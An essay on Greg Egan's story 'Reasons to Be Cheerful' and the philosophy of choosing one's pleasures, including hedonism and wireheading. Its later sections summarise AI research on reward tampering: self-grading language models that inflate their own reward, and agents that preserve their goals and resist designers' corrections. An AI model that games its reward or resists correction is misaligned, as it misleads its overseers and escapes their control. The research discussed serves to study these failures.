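# Greg Egan's "Reasons to Be Cheerful" and the problem of choosing what to enjoy

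## The story and how its device works

*Reasons to Be Cheerful* (1997) is a science-fiction story by the Australian writer Greg Egan about a man who has to decide, item by item, what will give him pleasure. Its narrator, Mark, loses the capacity for enjoyment as a boy. At thirty he receives a brain implant that restores the capacity without restoring any tastes, so he enjoys nearly everything to the same high degree. His doctors then give him mental controls for adjusting how much he enjoys each thing. The case is philosophically interesting because people choosing a career or a diet ordinarily consult what they already like, and Mark has almost no tastes to consult.

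Egan was born in Perth in 1961. He told Russell Farr, in the *Piffle interview* (1997), that he had a degree in mathematics, had worked as a programmer, mostly in jobs supporting medical research, and had made his living from writing since 1992. Many of his stories concern people who can inspect or alter how their own minds work. Egan selected the twenty stories in *The Best of Greg Egan*, including *Reasons to Be Cheerful*. Letson (2019), in *Russell Letson Reviews The Best of Greg Egan by Greg Egan*, quotes an afterword in which Egan says the thread running through most of them is the struggle to come to terms with a technology that reaches "the substrate underlying our values, our memories, and our identities".

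The story first appeared in April 1997 in issue 118 of the British magazine *Interzone*, and Egan collected it in *Luminous* the following year. AustLit's *Year's Best Science Fiction* page also lists it in the fifteenth of those annual anthologies. According to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Greg Egan Titles*, it won the *Interzone* readers' poll, came fifth among novelettes in the *Locus* awards, and in 2002 shared Japan's Seiun Award for a translated short story. It was also nominated for two Australian prizes, the Aurealis and the Ditmar. For his list of *Philosophers' Science Fiction / Speculative Fiction Recommendations* (2016), Eric Schwitzgebel asked professional philosophers for ten works each, and 48 replied. Eight recommended something by Egan, but only Ryan Nichols picked this story, for its treatment of "the psychology and philosophy of happiness".

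Egan told Farr that the story had taken him three months and that he was "happy with every word". In 2009 he told David Conyers, in *Virtual Worlds and Imagined Futures*, that it was his favourite among his short stories and felt like a jigsaw puzzle that nobody could have put together any other way. He also explained its odd construction in that interview. He had spent a few years wondering how to write about being able to choose precisely what makes you happy, then saw that the condition would be more vivid in someone who had first lost the ability to be happy at all. The illness that fills the opening third of the story gives him a character who needs the controls.

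Some readers have found Egan's view of the mind bleak. When one complained on a mailing list that his stories made life look meaningless, the critic Damien Broderick disagreed. In *Re: Egan*, Broderick (1999) read Egan as saying that no external meaning exists and that people can cope with this. He borrowed the story's title and called that a reason to be cheerful.

Three terms help describe what happens to Mark. Reward is the pleasure or satisfaction a mind feels in response to something or, in a learning machine, the numerical signal that plays the same role. Anhedonia is the inability to feel pleasure. Wireheading is getting reward by acting directly on the reward system instead of through the things it normally responds to.

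In the story, Mark never has the tumour operation, and the brain surgery that leads to the controls comes eighteen years after his cancer treatment. Short summaries tend to obscure this order. The entry *Egan, Greg* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, for instance, describes surgery for a brain tumour as leading to voluntary control over emotion.

### The tumour

In September 2004, shortly after his twelfth birthday, Mark becomes almost constantly happy. He sees nothing odd in this, since he has loving parents, a computer and plenty to read about particle physics. Then he starts vomiting and losing his balance. A scan shows a medulloblastoma, a malignant brain tumour, blocking one of the fluid-filled spaces in his brain. Tests on the fluid show that the tumour is producing large amounts of Leu-enkephalin, a short chain of amino acids that binds to some of the same receptors as morphine.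 In the story, this molecule is the brain's primary signal for happiness, which other systems modify to produce the various pleasant emotions. By a freak accident, the mutation that made the tumour cells divide also switched on the genes for making Leu-enkephalin.

The excess does not affect his reasoning. Mark knows that with surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, two patients in three live another five years. He can picture the danger exactly, as a walk across a railway bridge with rotten sleepers, but the picture does not frighten him. The nearest he comes to terror is something like the thrill of a fairground ride, and when his parents break down over the diagnosis, he comforts them. People normally feel bad about things they judge to be bad, but Mark no longer does.

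### Eighteen years of anhedonia

Mark's parents distrust two-to-one odds and pay sixty thousand dollars, probably by taking out a second mortgage, for a new treatment at a private hospital. The hospital quotes an 80 per cent five-year survival rate. Doctors first infuse a genetically engineered herpes virus that should infect only dividing tumour cells. Three days later they infuse a drug that is harmless until the virus activates it, so it poisons only the infected cells. The tumour shrinks at once, and within six weeks Mark's scans are clear.

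Mark goes home cured but finds no pleasure in anything. Music, junk food, programming and his friends' company all leave him with dread and shame. A psychologist suggests that he has learned to associate happiness with dying and is choosing misery for safety. Mark, who reads the biomedical literature between bouts of despair, first suspects that his brain has grown tolerant of Leu-enkephalin, but a study in cats seems to show that such tolerance would not last. Months later he theorises that the virus may have picked up a copy of the Leu-enkephalin gene from the tumour, which would have let it bind to every neuron with a receptor for that molecule. The drug would then have killed those neurons along with the cancer, and the pathways they used to stimulate would be withering for lack of input.

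Mark came up with the theory himself as a boy, and no doctor in the story confirms the part about the gene. A later MRI scan does show the dead regions, so the damage itself is certain.

Mark's condition is worse than an absence of enjoyment, because Egan treats mood as a balance of forces, and with nothing on the positive side, even slight depression dominates. Recognizing a friendly face uses some of the same brain circuitry as enjoyment, so other people seem contemptuous to him whatever they feel. At thirty he lives alone in Sydney on an allowance from the hospital's insurers, taking drugs that do little more than keep him out of total catatonia. He puts much of his effort into not inventing reasons for his sadness, and reflects that he would settle for a future of misery if the misery were always about something.

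### A network built from four thousand brains

In 2023 a biomedical engineer in Cape Town, Dr Durrani, offers Mark a prosthesis. She has restored sight, speech and movement to stroke patients by injecting a polymer foam into the damaged parts of their brains. The foam releases growth factors that draw in fibres from the surrounding neurons, and the polymer works as a network of electrochemical switches that tiny embedded processors can program. In Mark, it will replace the dead pleasure circuits. He comes to see the prosthesis as the part of him that feels pleasure, rather than a device that sends pleasure signals to some other part.

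A replacement needs a wiring pattern, and nobody has a record of Mark's. Durrani turns to a database of 20,000 people who died without brain injury, whose brains researchers froze, sliced and photographed under electron microscopes. She uses about 4,000 of them, all the men in their twenties and thirties, and superimposes their wiring. Where one man has neuron A connected to neuron B, and another has A connected to C, Mark gets both connections. If E₁ stands for the set of connections in the first donor, E₂ for those in the second, and so on, the starting network is the union

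E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ E₄₀₀₀

and each donor's own network lies inside it as a subset. An average would have behaved differently. It would have made rare tastes faint and common ones strong, and wherever Mark's own leanings were unusual, the majority would have outvoted them. In the union every taste is present at full strength, and removing connections can in principle lead to any one of the 4,000 men, or to someone who resembles none of them.

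Durrani expects the removal to happen by itself. The parts of Mark's brain that the virus spared should still hold traces of what he lost, including memories of formative experiences and of things he once enjoyed, and fragments of inborn structure. As the prosthesis interacts with those parts, the connections that work well with them will grow stronger and the others will weaken. She compares the prosthesis to an artificial limb that begins as a rough shape and adjusts with use, stretching when it falls short and shrinking when it bumps into things, until it matches the phantom limb implied by the patient's movements.

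Mark wakes to find every face in the room beautiful. He weeps over a bread roll and screams at Durrani when she stops him after three plates of food. These surges subside over the following days, but he still enjoys just as wide a range of things. During a listening test he gives a piece of Bach 20 out of 20, sees dismay on the tester's face, and realises that he has not scored any piece below 18. The same holds for paintings.

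Durrani then shows him a graph of how many artificial synapses have changed state each day since the operation. A large number changed on the first day, about half as many on the second, and about a tenth as many on the third. From the fourth day on, there has been only background noise.

Pictures of disease and starvation distress Mark as they would anyone, and he can worry about his own future, whereas with the tumour he was simply blissful. This follows from how the device combines the donors. If Mark enjoys whatever at least one of the 4,000 enjoyed, he can dislike only what none of them enjoyed. He loves both Bach and Chuck Berry because each had admirers among the donors, but famine distresses him because no donor was glad to see it.

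### Why the network did not narrow

The graph rules out the explanation that the foam was too rigid to change. It changed a great deal on the first day, when it had to adjust to a living brain, and Durrani says she can still push it in any direction. But nothing in the rest of Mark's brain fitted any one man's tastes closely enough, compared with the alternatives, to make the network settle on them.

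His history makes this believable. He was twelve when the virus struck and had few settled tastes, and he acquired no new ones over the next eighteen years because nothing could reward him. He remembers some early favourites, such as salty food and a kind of music he calls njari, but Egan does not spell out why these memories fail to help. One reading is that they survive as facts about the past. Mark knows that he used to crave salt, much as he might know it about a cousin, but knowing it does not affect how anything tastes to him now.

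Durrani can't use Mark's genes to choose among the donors either. She explains that at least 2,000 genes play a role in brain development, and that every donor would share roughly the same small proportion of them with Mark. Some of the dead men must have been closer to him in temperament than others, but she can't tell which.

Mark takes the result as a judgment on himself. Through all the dark years he had believed that he carried a seed of the person he might have become, and now he feels like "a dead husk, blowing around in other peoples' sunlight". That judgment goes further than the evidence supports. Too little of his earlier self survived to select among the donors, which is a real loss, but his memory, knowledge and reasoning are intact, and so is whatever in him objects to loving everything.

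### How much of the neuroscience is invented

Egan told Conyers that the science in some of his writing is "extremely speculative", and much of the science in this story is. Medulloblastoma and Leu-enkephalin are real, and in the 1990s researchers were already testing treatments that paired a herpes gene with a drug it activates. Egan invented the tumour that causes happiness and the virus that picks up a gene and targets pleasure neurons. Opioid molecules contribute to pleasure in real brains, but no single one carries the signal for it the way Leu-enkephalin does for Mark.

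The prosthesis is entirely fictional. Slicing and photographing brain tissue is a real method, but Egan chose the date of 2023 for a library of 20,000 complete human brains to suit the plot. In an interview published nine months after the story, he told Marisa O'Keeffe that scans of living people were much too crude to map the brain's trillions of connections. He thought that even once computers were powerful enough to run a software copy of a person, making the copy might still be fifty years away. Durrani's merging rule also assumes that each neuron in one brain has an identifiable counterpart in every other, which is not true of human brains. Even if it were, combining the men's neural connections would not necessarily combine what they enjoyed, but Egan stipulates that it does because the predicament he wants depends on it.

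### The controls

Durrani offers to switch the prosthesis off, which would need no surgery and would return Mark to where he started. After he tells her to do it, she mentions an alternative she has been discussing with her ethics committee. Since the network will not narrow by itself, someone could narrow it deliberately, making some things more pleasurable than others. Mark assumes the committee would pick his favourite music and his vocation for him. Durrani is scandalised. She means to reprogram the processors so that he can choose for himself, and he agrees.

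Mark operates the controls by imagining them. Luke De Vries, one of her researchers, trains him to picture a cherry-red horizontal slider at the bottom of his field of view. Software monitors his visual cortex and detects the image. When Mark imagines the slider's button moving, it moves, and the strength of his pleasure changes with it.

They try it with Beethoven playing in the laboratory. The button stands at about 19. Mark asks how anyone can try to like something less, and De Vries tells him not to try, only to picture the button sliding to the left. Mark gets it down to 10. The music is still pleasant but no longer enthrals him, as if he had realised halfway through a stirring speech that the speaker did not believe a word of it. This shocks him but also gives him hope. He thinks that a piece he had barely heard before should not have enraptured him, and that he has just removed the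 false response in a few seconds.

De Vries adds sliders in other colours for the other main systems in the prosthesis, since an experience such as sex may engage several at once. Mark can reverse any setting, but repeated adjustments also change the underlying network, so that after some weeks a chosen response begins to occur without the controls. He is doing by hand what Durrani had hoped his surviving brain would do unaided. The important difference from her first plan is that his surviving brain would also have determined whether to raise or lower each response, whereas the sliders can be moved either way.

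Back in Sydney, Mark takes up running and finds work in a bookshop, where he uses the controls to make himself able to prefer one person to the rest. He falls in love with a customer, Julia, who leaves him after he tells her how his feelings arose, and he lets the grief pass without touching the sliders. In the last scene his father, whom he had not spoken to for years, visits his flat and looks out towards the Parramatta river, where a storm drain is spilling oil and litter into the water. His father asks doubtfully whether he is happy with the area, and Mark answers, "I like it here."

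## Why Mark does not simply turn the pleasure up

Julia takes Mark's explanation well at first, saying that he chose her and she chose him. The next evening he comes home to a message from her and makes himself start dinner before playing it. She says that after a day's thought she finds it all too strange and too sick, and that she will not carry on a relationship with 4,000 dead men. Mark sits on the floor and considers what to feel. He could use the controls to be happy that he is free again, that he is better off without her, or that she is better off without him. He could also flood his brain with pleasure for no reason. Instead he cries while the vegetables burn, and the smell makes him think of cauterising a wound.

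Egan never states why Mark leaves the controls alone. Mark can't object to adjusting his feelings as such, because he had turned up a slider the night before to feel closer to Julia. A better explanation is his wish before the operation that, if he had to be miserable, the misery should be about something. This grief is about something, unlike his eighteen years of despair. If he made himself happy now, he would feel fine about bad news, as he did when he had the tumour.

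A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure is good in itself, will find the refusal hard to justify. Mark could have had a pleasant evening without harming anyone, but he chose a painful one.

### Three kinds of wireheading

Turning up the pleasure would be a form of wireheading, but people use that word for three different things. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a program that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. At each step its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Suppose the grid holds one diamond and three rocks. The most the program can earn by doing its job is 1, with the diamond inside and the rocks outside. It could earn more by:

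- overwriting the score with any number it likes;
- interfering with the sensor, so that rocks register as diamonds and a goal area holding all four objects scores 4;
- rewriting the rule, so that rocks count in its favour, which would also give 4.

In humans, an electrode in the brain's reward pathways overwrites the score, a convincing virtual reality interferes with the sensor, and a change of taste rewrites the rule. Usage varies. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, an online post, counts only overwriting the score as wireheading, while Everitt and colleagues class electrodes as tampering with the reward function.

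Mark's tumour made him happy whatever happened to him. The controls instead set how much pleasure he gets from each thing, so after he lowers Beethoven to 10, he still needs to hear some Beethoven to get that pleasure. But if he turned everything up to the maximum, no event could make him more or less happy, and he would have recreated the tumour's effect.

Interfering with the sensor has no clear counterpart in the story, but researchers have produced a version of it in language models. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models for 500 rounds each on classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. In one condition a model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another it graded itself, but an outside measure of quality set the reward, and in a third it did no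 grading. On summaries, one model's self-awarded reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With no self-grading, both figures were about 0.20. Even when the grades had no effect on reward, self-grading models overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades were the reward, so the incentive explains only part of the inflation. The result is consistent with reward maximisation. If honest work earns at most 0.8 a round, say, and a self-awarded grade always earns 1, a model gains at least 0.2 each time it inflates its grade. The experiment shows how training on a corruptible number affects behaviour, but it has no bearing on whether more felt pleasure would be good for someone like Mark.

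### The boy, the evangelist and the pub

On his first night back from Cape Town, Mark follows the Saturday crowds from the train into the centre of Sydney. He stops outside a pub and watches people drinking and dancing. He could join them now, and he can almost feel the dead donors urging him to. Then he sees a boy of ten or twelve crouched in the alley beside the pub, breathing from a plastic bag. The boy looks up with a blissful smile, and Mark backs away.

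A man touches Mark's shoulder, tells him that Jesus loves him and that his search is over, and hands him a pamphlet. Mark looks at the man's face and decides that he has stumbled on a way to produce Leu-enkephalin at will and, not knowing this, has concluded that his happiness comes from God. Mark feels horror and pity. He at least had known about his tumour, and even the boy sniffing glue knows what he is doing.

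Mark then wonders about the people in the pub, who are also getting pleasure from alcohol, music and company. He can't find the point at which justifiable happiness turns into what the evangelist has. On the way back to the station, he sees the laughing couples around him as anatomical figures with the skin removed. He concludes that life is unbearable without happiness, but that "as an end in itself, it was not enough".

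Mark's diagnosis of the evangelist is a guess from one look at a stranger's face, and Egan doesn't confirm it. But the scene separates two complaints about pleasure. The evangelist is wrong about where his happiness comes from, but the boy isn't, so anything wrong with the boy's happiness must be something other than self-deception.

Mark later faces this difficulty himself. When running begins to feel too good to be true, he asks whether it is any different from sniffing glue, and reassures himself that he isn't deceiving himself or hurting anyone. But he could also turn the pleasure up without doing either. He notices this when he considers giving up on relationships and making masturbation so satisfying that he would want nothing more. He doesn't do it, even though it would be honest and harmless.

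### The case for turning it up

The philosopher David Pearce has argued since the 1990s that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering. A website about utilitarianism once hosted the text of Egan's story, but the hedonist writers whose work is closest to its subject do not mention it in their arguments.

In his 1999 HedWeb essay, *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, Pearce treats drugs and electrodes as crude stopgaps. He wants a genetic change that raises the level of well-being around which each person's moods fluctuate. He argues that natural selection set the present level, favouring discontented ancestors because they left more offspring. In the revised essay, Pearce (2026) compares raising the level to treating phenylketonuria, a genetic disorder whose worst effects a special diet can prevent. On this view, the happiness people call natural has no special authority,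 because natural selection produced it without regard to how anyone felt.

He also rejects the comparison with a machine that games its reward. A machine's reward stands in for its designers' goal, so the machine can get the reward without achieving the goal. He argues that an organism has no designer and that its feelings are its own evaluation of how it is doing.

Mark's first use of the controls is a problem for this argument. His rapture over Beethoven conflicted with his judgment that it was misplaced, and both were his own. Pearce could reply that Mark is a special case because the rapture came from other men's wiring. But people without implants also disown some of their pleasures, as some smokers do when they try to quit.

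The standard image of wireheading comes from experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954. They put electrodes into rats' brains and let the animals trigger a current by pressing a lever. Each pulse lasted less than a second, according to Pearce's first edition, so a rat had to keep pressing. Everitt and colleagues describe the rats as forgetting to eat and sleep. In this line of research, rats pressed for a day and a night without rest and crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever. Pearce gives the top rate as 10,000 presses an hour in his first edition and 7,000 in his revision. He notes in the first edition that rats reached such rates only when the electrode was in the most rewarding areas.

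Pearce has changed his mind about what the rats felt. In 1999 he used them to argue that endless pleasure would not become boring, because the brain builds up no tolerance to stimulation of these areas. In the revision he describes the rat as "urgently miserable". He bases this on work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues, who separated wanting, the drive to obtain something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. When researchers depleted dopamine in one part of the reward circuit, animals stopped seeking rewards but still showed signs of enjoying them. Pearce now thinks the electrodes caused extreme wanting without much liking.

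If he is right, the rats weren't feeling great pleasure, so they are poor evidence against a life of it. But he can no longer use them to show that pleasure never grows dull. "Miserable" is also too strong a word, since the rate of pressing shows how hard a rat will work, not how it feels.

Wanting and liking are also separate in the story. The tumour floods Mark with an opioid, the kind of chemical that Pearce links to liking, and he becomes serene without becoming compulsive. The controls are more dangerous. When Mark turns them up in the bookshop to notice a customer, he finds that "the higher the settings, the more I wanted to increase them". He does not keep raising them because he has fixed limits in advance.

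Human patients seem less easily trapped than rats. According to Pearce's first edition, only depressed or deeply unhappy people stimulate themselves compulsively. If so, Mark was most likely to give in on the evening of Julia's message. In the revision, Pearce also cites patients who have electrodes in a different area of the brain to treat severe depression. When the treatment works, these patients report relief and a renewed interest in work and other people, and they don't crave more current.

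Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, accepts that most wireheading would go badly and tries to design a version that wouldn't. Drugs fail, he argues, because the brain responds less to each dose and then rebounds into feeling bad. Electrodes seem to avoid that problem, but they can lead users to neglect everything else. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria: fast (excitement and drive), slow (relaxation and affection) and spiritual (a sense of the big picture). He proposes rewiring the brain so that each kind temporarily weakens its own appeal and makes the next one easier to reach. His two imaginary wireheads are always happy but never get stuck in one state, working with intense zest in the morning, exploring strange and creative states in the afternoon, and relaxing blissfully at night.

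This would fix the problem Mark has in the bookshop, where pleasure feeds on itself and he has to hold it back by an act of will. Gómez-Emilsson also wants his wireheads to keep learning and earning, because otherwise minds that care nothing for how they feel would outcompete them. The design keeps people moving between activities but doesn't give them a reason to think any activity is worth doing, though a hedonist would say they don't need one.

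### Whether happiness is the only thing that counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, denies that happiness is all that matters. In an essay on Read the Sequences, *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he recalls the futurist Greg Stock telling him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be far more fun than real science. Yudkowsky agreed this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them.

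Yudkowsky grants that people tend to do what makes them happy, but he doesn't think it follows that happiness is their only reason. If he takes ibuprofen so that he can finish writing something, he values both the relief and the writing. A hedonist who claims that only happiness has value would have to show that nothing else ever counts, even a little. But Yudkowsky does think joy matters. He would see no value in a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a closed room that nobody ever entered, and a discovery has its full value for him only if someone really makes it and someone takes joy in it. He would refuse a simulated world even if a pill could make him forget it was simulated, so his objection isn't that knowing the truth would spoil the fun.

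Mark reaches nearly the same view as Yudkowsky outside the pub, where he decides that happiness is necessary but not enough. But Yudkowsky can list other things he wants, including art, science, love, freedom and friendship, and he can turn down the pill because he already cares about discovery. When Mark gets the controls, he can't yet name anything else he wants.

In the 1999 essay, Pearce explains reactions like Yudkowsky's by arguing that evolution attached feelings to ideas as well as to food and sex, and that disgust at the thought of becoming a wirehead is one result. He may be right, but that doesn't show that the reaction is mistaken. Evolution also explains why parents love their children, and few people think that gives parents a reason to stop loving them.

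Part of the disgust may come from picturing wireheading as something squalid. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a much better kind, in which a person walks through the woods at sunrise feeling the joy of a first child's birth together with the excitement of glimpsing relativity for the first time. Engineers could add a sense of profound meaning too. The reviewer thinks that boredom and emptiness would no longer be the problem, but the worry would remain that these feelings were a kind of cheating and had nothing to do with anything good. Mark has the same worry about his own future. He thinks he could end up content with everything he has chosen even if all the choices were wrong.

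### Would a higher scale help?

Suppose Mark has a free evening and could go running, read a novel or watch a film. With the prosthesis as Durrani first set it, he might rate these 20, 19 and 18. After adjusting the controls, he might rate them 16, 8 and 2. The first ratings give him little reason to choose one activity over another, and if rain took three points off the run, it would drop from first place to last. With the second ratings, the run would still score 13 in the rain, well ahead of the novel.

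Judged by pleasure alone, however, the first set is better. If Mark chose at random from it every night, he would average 19, while the best choice in the second set gives him only 16. A hedonist should tell him to keep the high ratings and stop worrying about what to pick, unless the high ratings would reduce his pleasure later. They might, because when Mark goes back to studying online, every subject fascinates him and he makes slow progress in all of them, which is a poor way to prepare for a career.

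Pearce replies that a mind can rate everything highly and still tell things apart. In the abstract of a 2025 talk on HedWeb, he describes "information-sensitive gradients of bliss", levels of well-being that rise and fall with events but never drop below neutral. Adding 20 to each of Mark's adjusted ratings would make them 36, 28 and 22. The gaps stay the same, so the run still ranks first in the rain. Mark's original ratings were useless because they were bunched just under a ceiling of 20, and a longer scale would remove that ceiling. Pearce adds that some people are already much happier than average and function perfectly well.

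This answers the practical problem but may not answer Mark's objection. Suppose grief rates −10, an ordinary day 0 and being in love 10, and Mark raises them all by 12. Losing Julia would still take him down 20 points, from 22 to 2, so he would have as much reason as before to avoid such losses. But he would spend the evening of her message feeling mildly pleased. Pearce, who told an interviewer on HedWeb that he wanted "a more civilized signalling system" in place of suffering, would see this as pure gain. Mark seems to want more from grief than a signal, because he wants losing someone to feel bad rather than just less good.

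Pearce's proposal doesn't depend on hedonism, either. In the revision he accepts that flourishing also involves achievement, relationships and knowledge, and says he only wants to raise people's baseline level of pleasure. Mark could agree and still not know how to set the controls, because raising every rating by the same amount keeps a person's tastes in the same order. If he rates three things at 19 each, adding 20 makes them all 39. He has to create any differences himself, and he can't use pleasure to decide what they should be, since he can make any of the three the most enjoyable.

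## Changing one's preferences by the preferences one already has

Mark can't use pleasure to set the controls, but he has other preferences, and he could ask which settings would serve those best. A well-known argument in AI theory implies that anyone who reasons this way will refuse many changes. Suppose a woman wants to protect a forest, and someone offers her a pill that would make her want to log it. She foresees that she would cut the trees down if she took it, and her present preferences are against that, so she refuses, even if logging would make her perfectly content.

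In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the general argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues put this argument into mathematical form and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

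### Three agents at a chessboard

In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it does something in the world and can also choose the utility function that its next version will have. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it, in this case between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the utility it expects at every step, and each step counts for a fixed fraction γ of the one before. If it expects the same utility u every time, the total is

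u + γu + γ²u + … = u / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, the highest possible total is 10, for a perfect score of 1 at every step.

Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that calculate this total differently:

- The hedonistic agent scores each future outcome with the utility function it will have by then.
- The ignorant agent scores everything with its present function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
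- The realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts how its altered self would really behave.

"Hedonistic" is only a label here. The agent need not feel anything, and it has no theory about pleasure.

In their example, a program plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its reward depends on whether its moves are legal and on who wins, and its utility function returns that reward. The program then discovers a bug that lets it type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that gives 1 to everything.

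Suppose the program averages 0.6 a step when it plays properly. After the replacement it would have no reason to prefer good moves to bad ones, so suppose it would then average 0.1. With γ at 0.9, the agents would value their options like this:

| Agent | Keep the function | Replace it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Doesn't care either way |
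| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects 10 because its new function will give full marks to every position, including lost ones. Of the three agents, only this one scores its future with the new function, so only it gains from an easier one. The ignorant agent wrongly expects to keep playing well, so it may wreck itself by accident. The realistic agent would get 0.6 for the move it is making now and only 0.9 from all the bad chess that would follow.

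Everitt and colleagues prove that, in any environment, an optimal plan for the hedonistic agent is to switch to a utility function that always returns 1. They also prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal plan, every later version of it will keep choosing the actions that are best by its original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for instance to think faster.

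These theorems are about idealised agents that already know what every change to themselves would do. The paper concedes that the realistic agent's success is nearly a tautology, since success means scoring well by the original function, which is what the agent maximises. If the designers wrote that function badly, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent hacking the chess program to send a reward of 1 without a win, which is a kind of wireheading. The 2019 paper on reward tampering, which Everitt also worked on, added that a version of the ignorant agent has an advantage when its designers want to correct it. It doesn't consider how a new function would change its later behaviour, so it has no reason to stop them.

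### When preferences conflict

If someone's preference changes from A to B, they will be happy with B afterwards. That later happiness is a reason to accept the change only if they care about it now, and they may care about other things more. It may seem odd for them to judge the change by their current preferences, since they will have to live with the result. But if being content afterwards were enough, people should accept any change that made them want something easy to get, or that made them indifferent to killing.

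Egan wrote about that last change in another story, "Axiomatic". Ellis (2014), in *Recovered Writing*, discusses its narrator, Mark Carver, who wants to kill the man who murdered his wife, Amy. Carver can't do it because he believes killing is wrong, so he buys a brain implant that will make him believe, for three days, that human life is nothing special. He kills the man, but the new belief applies to Amy too, and even before the killing he finds his love and grief for her absurd. After the implant shuts off, he remembers how peaceful this felt and decides to make the change permanent.

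Ellis analyses the story using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires (desires to do things) and second-order desires (desires about which desires to have). In Frankfurt's view, a person has free will when he can have the will he wants. Carver wants to be willing to kill, and the implant makes him willing, so by this test it gives him the will he wanted. Ellis still calls the decision foolhardy, because Carver didn't foresee how far the belief would spread.

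A realistic agent would have foreseen it. But even with better foresight, Carver would differ from that agent, whose utility function combines everything it cares about into one ranking. Carver wants revenge and also thinks killing is wrong. When he suppresses the second preference to satisfy the first, he is using a preference he already has, as the argument requires. So the argument isn't a reason to keep every preference one has. A smoker can use it to justify losing the craving for cigarettes, if staying healthy matters more to him. It only rules out changes that are worse by a person's preferences taken together, and someone as divided as Carver may have no settled overall preference.

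Carver's second decision also differs from his first, because by the time he chooses the permanent change he has spent three days without his old beliefs and misses the relief. Each step can look reasonable to the person taking it, even if the last would have horrified the person who took the first.

According to a summary for readers of his essays, Yudkowsky argues in *Changing Emotions* (2009) that new emotions would be desirable but that people should create them slowly and conservatively, preferably with superintelligent help. His example is the phrase "change sex", which is easy to say but describes a change to a mind that would be extraordinarily complex and full of hidden problems. Carver's implant has the same difficulty. "Human life is nothing special" is easy to say, but Carver had not worked out what else in his mind depended on its being false.

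Egan doesn't object to self-modification in principle. He told O'Keeffe that human nature is "a physical thing" and that people will eventually transform it as much as they like. In another 1998 interview, with Carlos Pavón, he said that science can explain where some moral instincts come from but can't determine whether people should accept them. In 2009 he told Russell Blackford it was "logically unavoidable" that people who became software would be able to manipulate themselves.

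Many people who write about the dangers of AI admire Egan's fiction, but he told Blackford he was amazed by proposals to put a benign superintelligence in charge of the planet before a hostile one could enslave everybody. He said anyone who thought an AI was overwhelmingly likely to rewrite itself into near-omnipotence was "waving their hands at close to the speed of light".

### What Mark keeps

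The chess program starts with a goal it can protect, but Mark starts with almost no particular tastes, so he has to decide what to keep when he first becomes able to change himself.

He keeps the two rules he applied to his running, not to deceive himself and not to hurt anyone. He says he took them from "the core of the dead child inside me". He also has some ordinary wishes. Before the operation he wanted a job, a family and love, because he knew he had missed them. Now he wants to stay healthy and be monogamous.

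Mark sets several of the controls according to his wish to be healthy. He could bring back his childhood craving for salty junk food, but he decides to crave nothing worse than fruit. Using software that alters his image on a screen, he finds he could be happy with almost any body. He gives zero to an obese version of himself and zero to a hugely muscular one, then gives a lean, wiry build 16 out of 20, because he doesn't want to die of a heart attack at 55. When he takes up running, he keeps the pleasure low enough to still notice an injury. In each case he changes a taste to suit a preference he leaves alone, and a realistic agent could approve of all these changes.

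Choosing a sexual orientation is harder. Because the donors included both straight and gay men, Mark is equally attracted to men and women. He thinks monogamy would be easier if he were attracted to only one sex, but that is no reason to choose one over the other. His two rules don't help, since he could choose either without lying to himself or harming anybody. He tries to find out what his orientation would have been, but later research has discredited the genetic claims he remembers, and his childhood brain scans aren't detailed enough to show it. He knows which choice would make his life easier, but he wonders "whose life would I be living?" if he picked donors for their convenience.

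While working in the bookshop, the narrator reads constantly. He can tell skilled writers from clumsy ones and honest writers from fakes, but he enjoys them all. He could use this judgment to set the controls for books so that he enjoys the better ones more, but he has no comparable way to choose whom to love.

### The bookshop experiment

For weeks Mark spends five hours a day at the counter, hoping to want one person even slightly more than the rest. He can see which customers are good-looking, witty or charming, but this doesn't make him want them more. Waiting for the right person won't help, because the donors, between them, loved every kind of person.

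So he turns all the relevant controls down to 3 or 4 and leaves them there for a week. People become hardly more interesting to him than pieces of wood. On the first day of spring, a woman comes in two minutes after the shop opens. They are alone, and he has no special reason to choose her. As she looks through the books, he slowly raises the controls.

Each increase makes him want another, so he has fixed his limits in advance. Suppose at 4 he would like to be at 6, and at 6 he would like to be at 9. If he decided as he went along, he would have no reason to stop before the top of the scale. When the woman reaches the counter, he is half triumphant and half sick with shame, but his feelings for her seem genuine to him.

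He had also promised himself not to approach her. This was only supposed to be practice in noticing someone, and he could ask out the tenth or hundredth woman who resembled her. Instead he immediately invites her for coffee. While she decides, he feels a pain in his chest that he hadn't planned, which he attributes to "something in the ruins of me". She accepts and tells him her name is Julia.

### Stability or capture

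Soon Mark thinks about Julia all the time and wants her to be happy and safe. He doubts that these feelings can be real when he could remove them by shifting a few buttons, even if they are strong enough to keep him "from wanting to touch that dial". Some nights he lies awake wondering whether he is turning himself into a slave or a dangerous obsessive. He can't understand why he doesn't want to be free.

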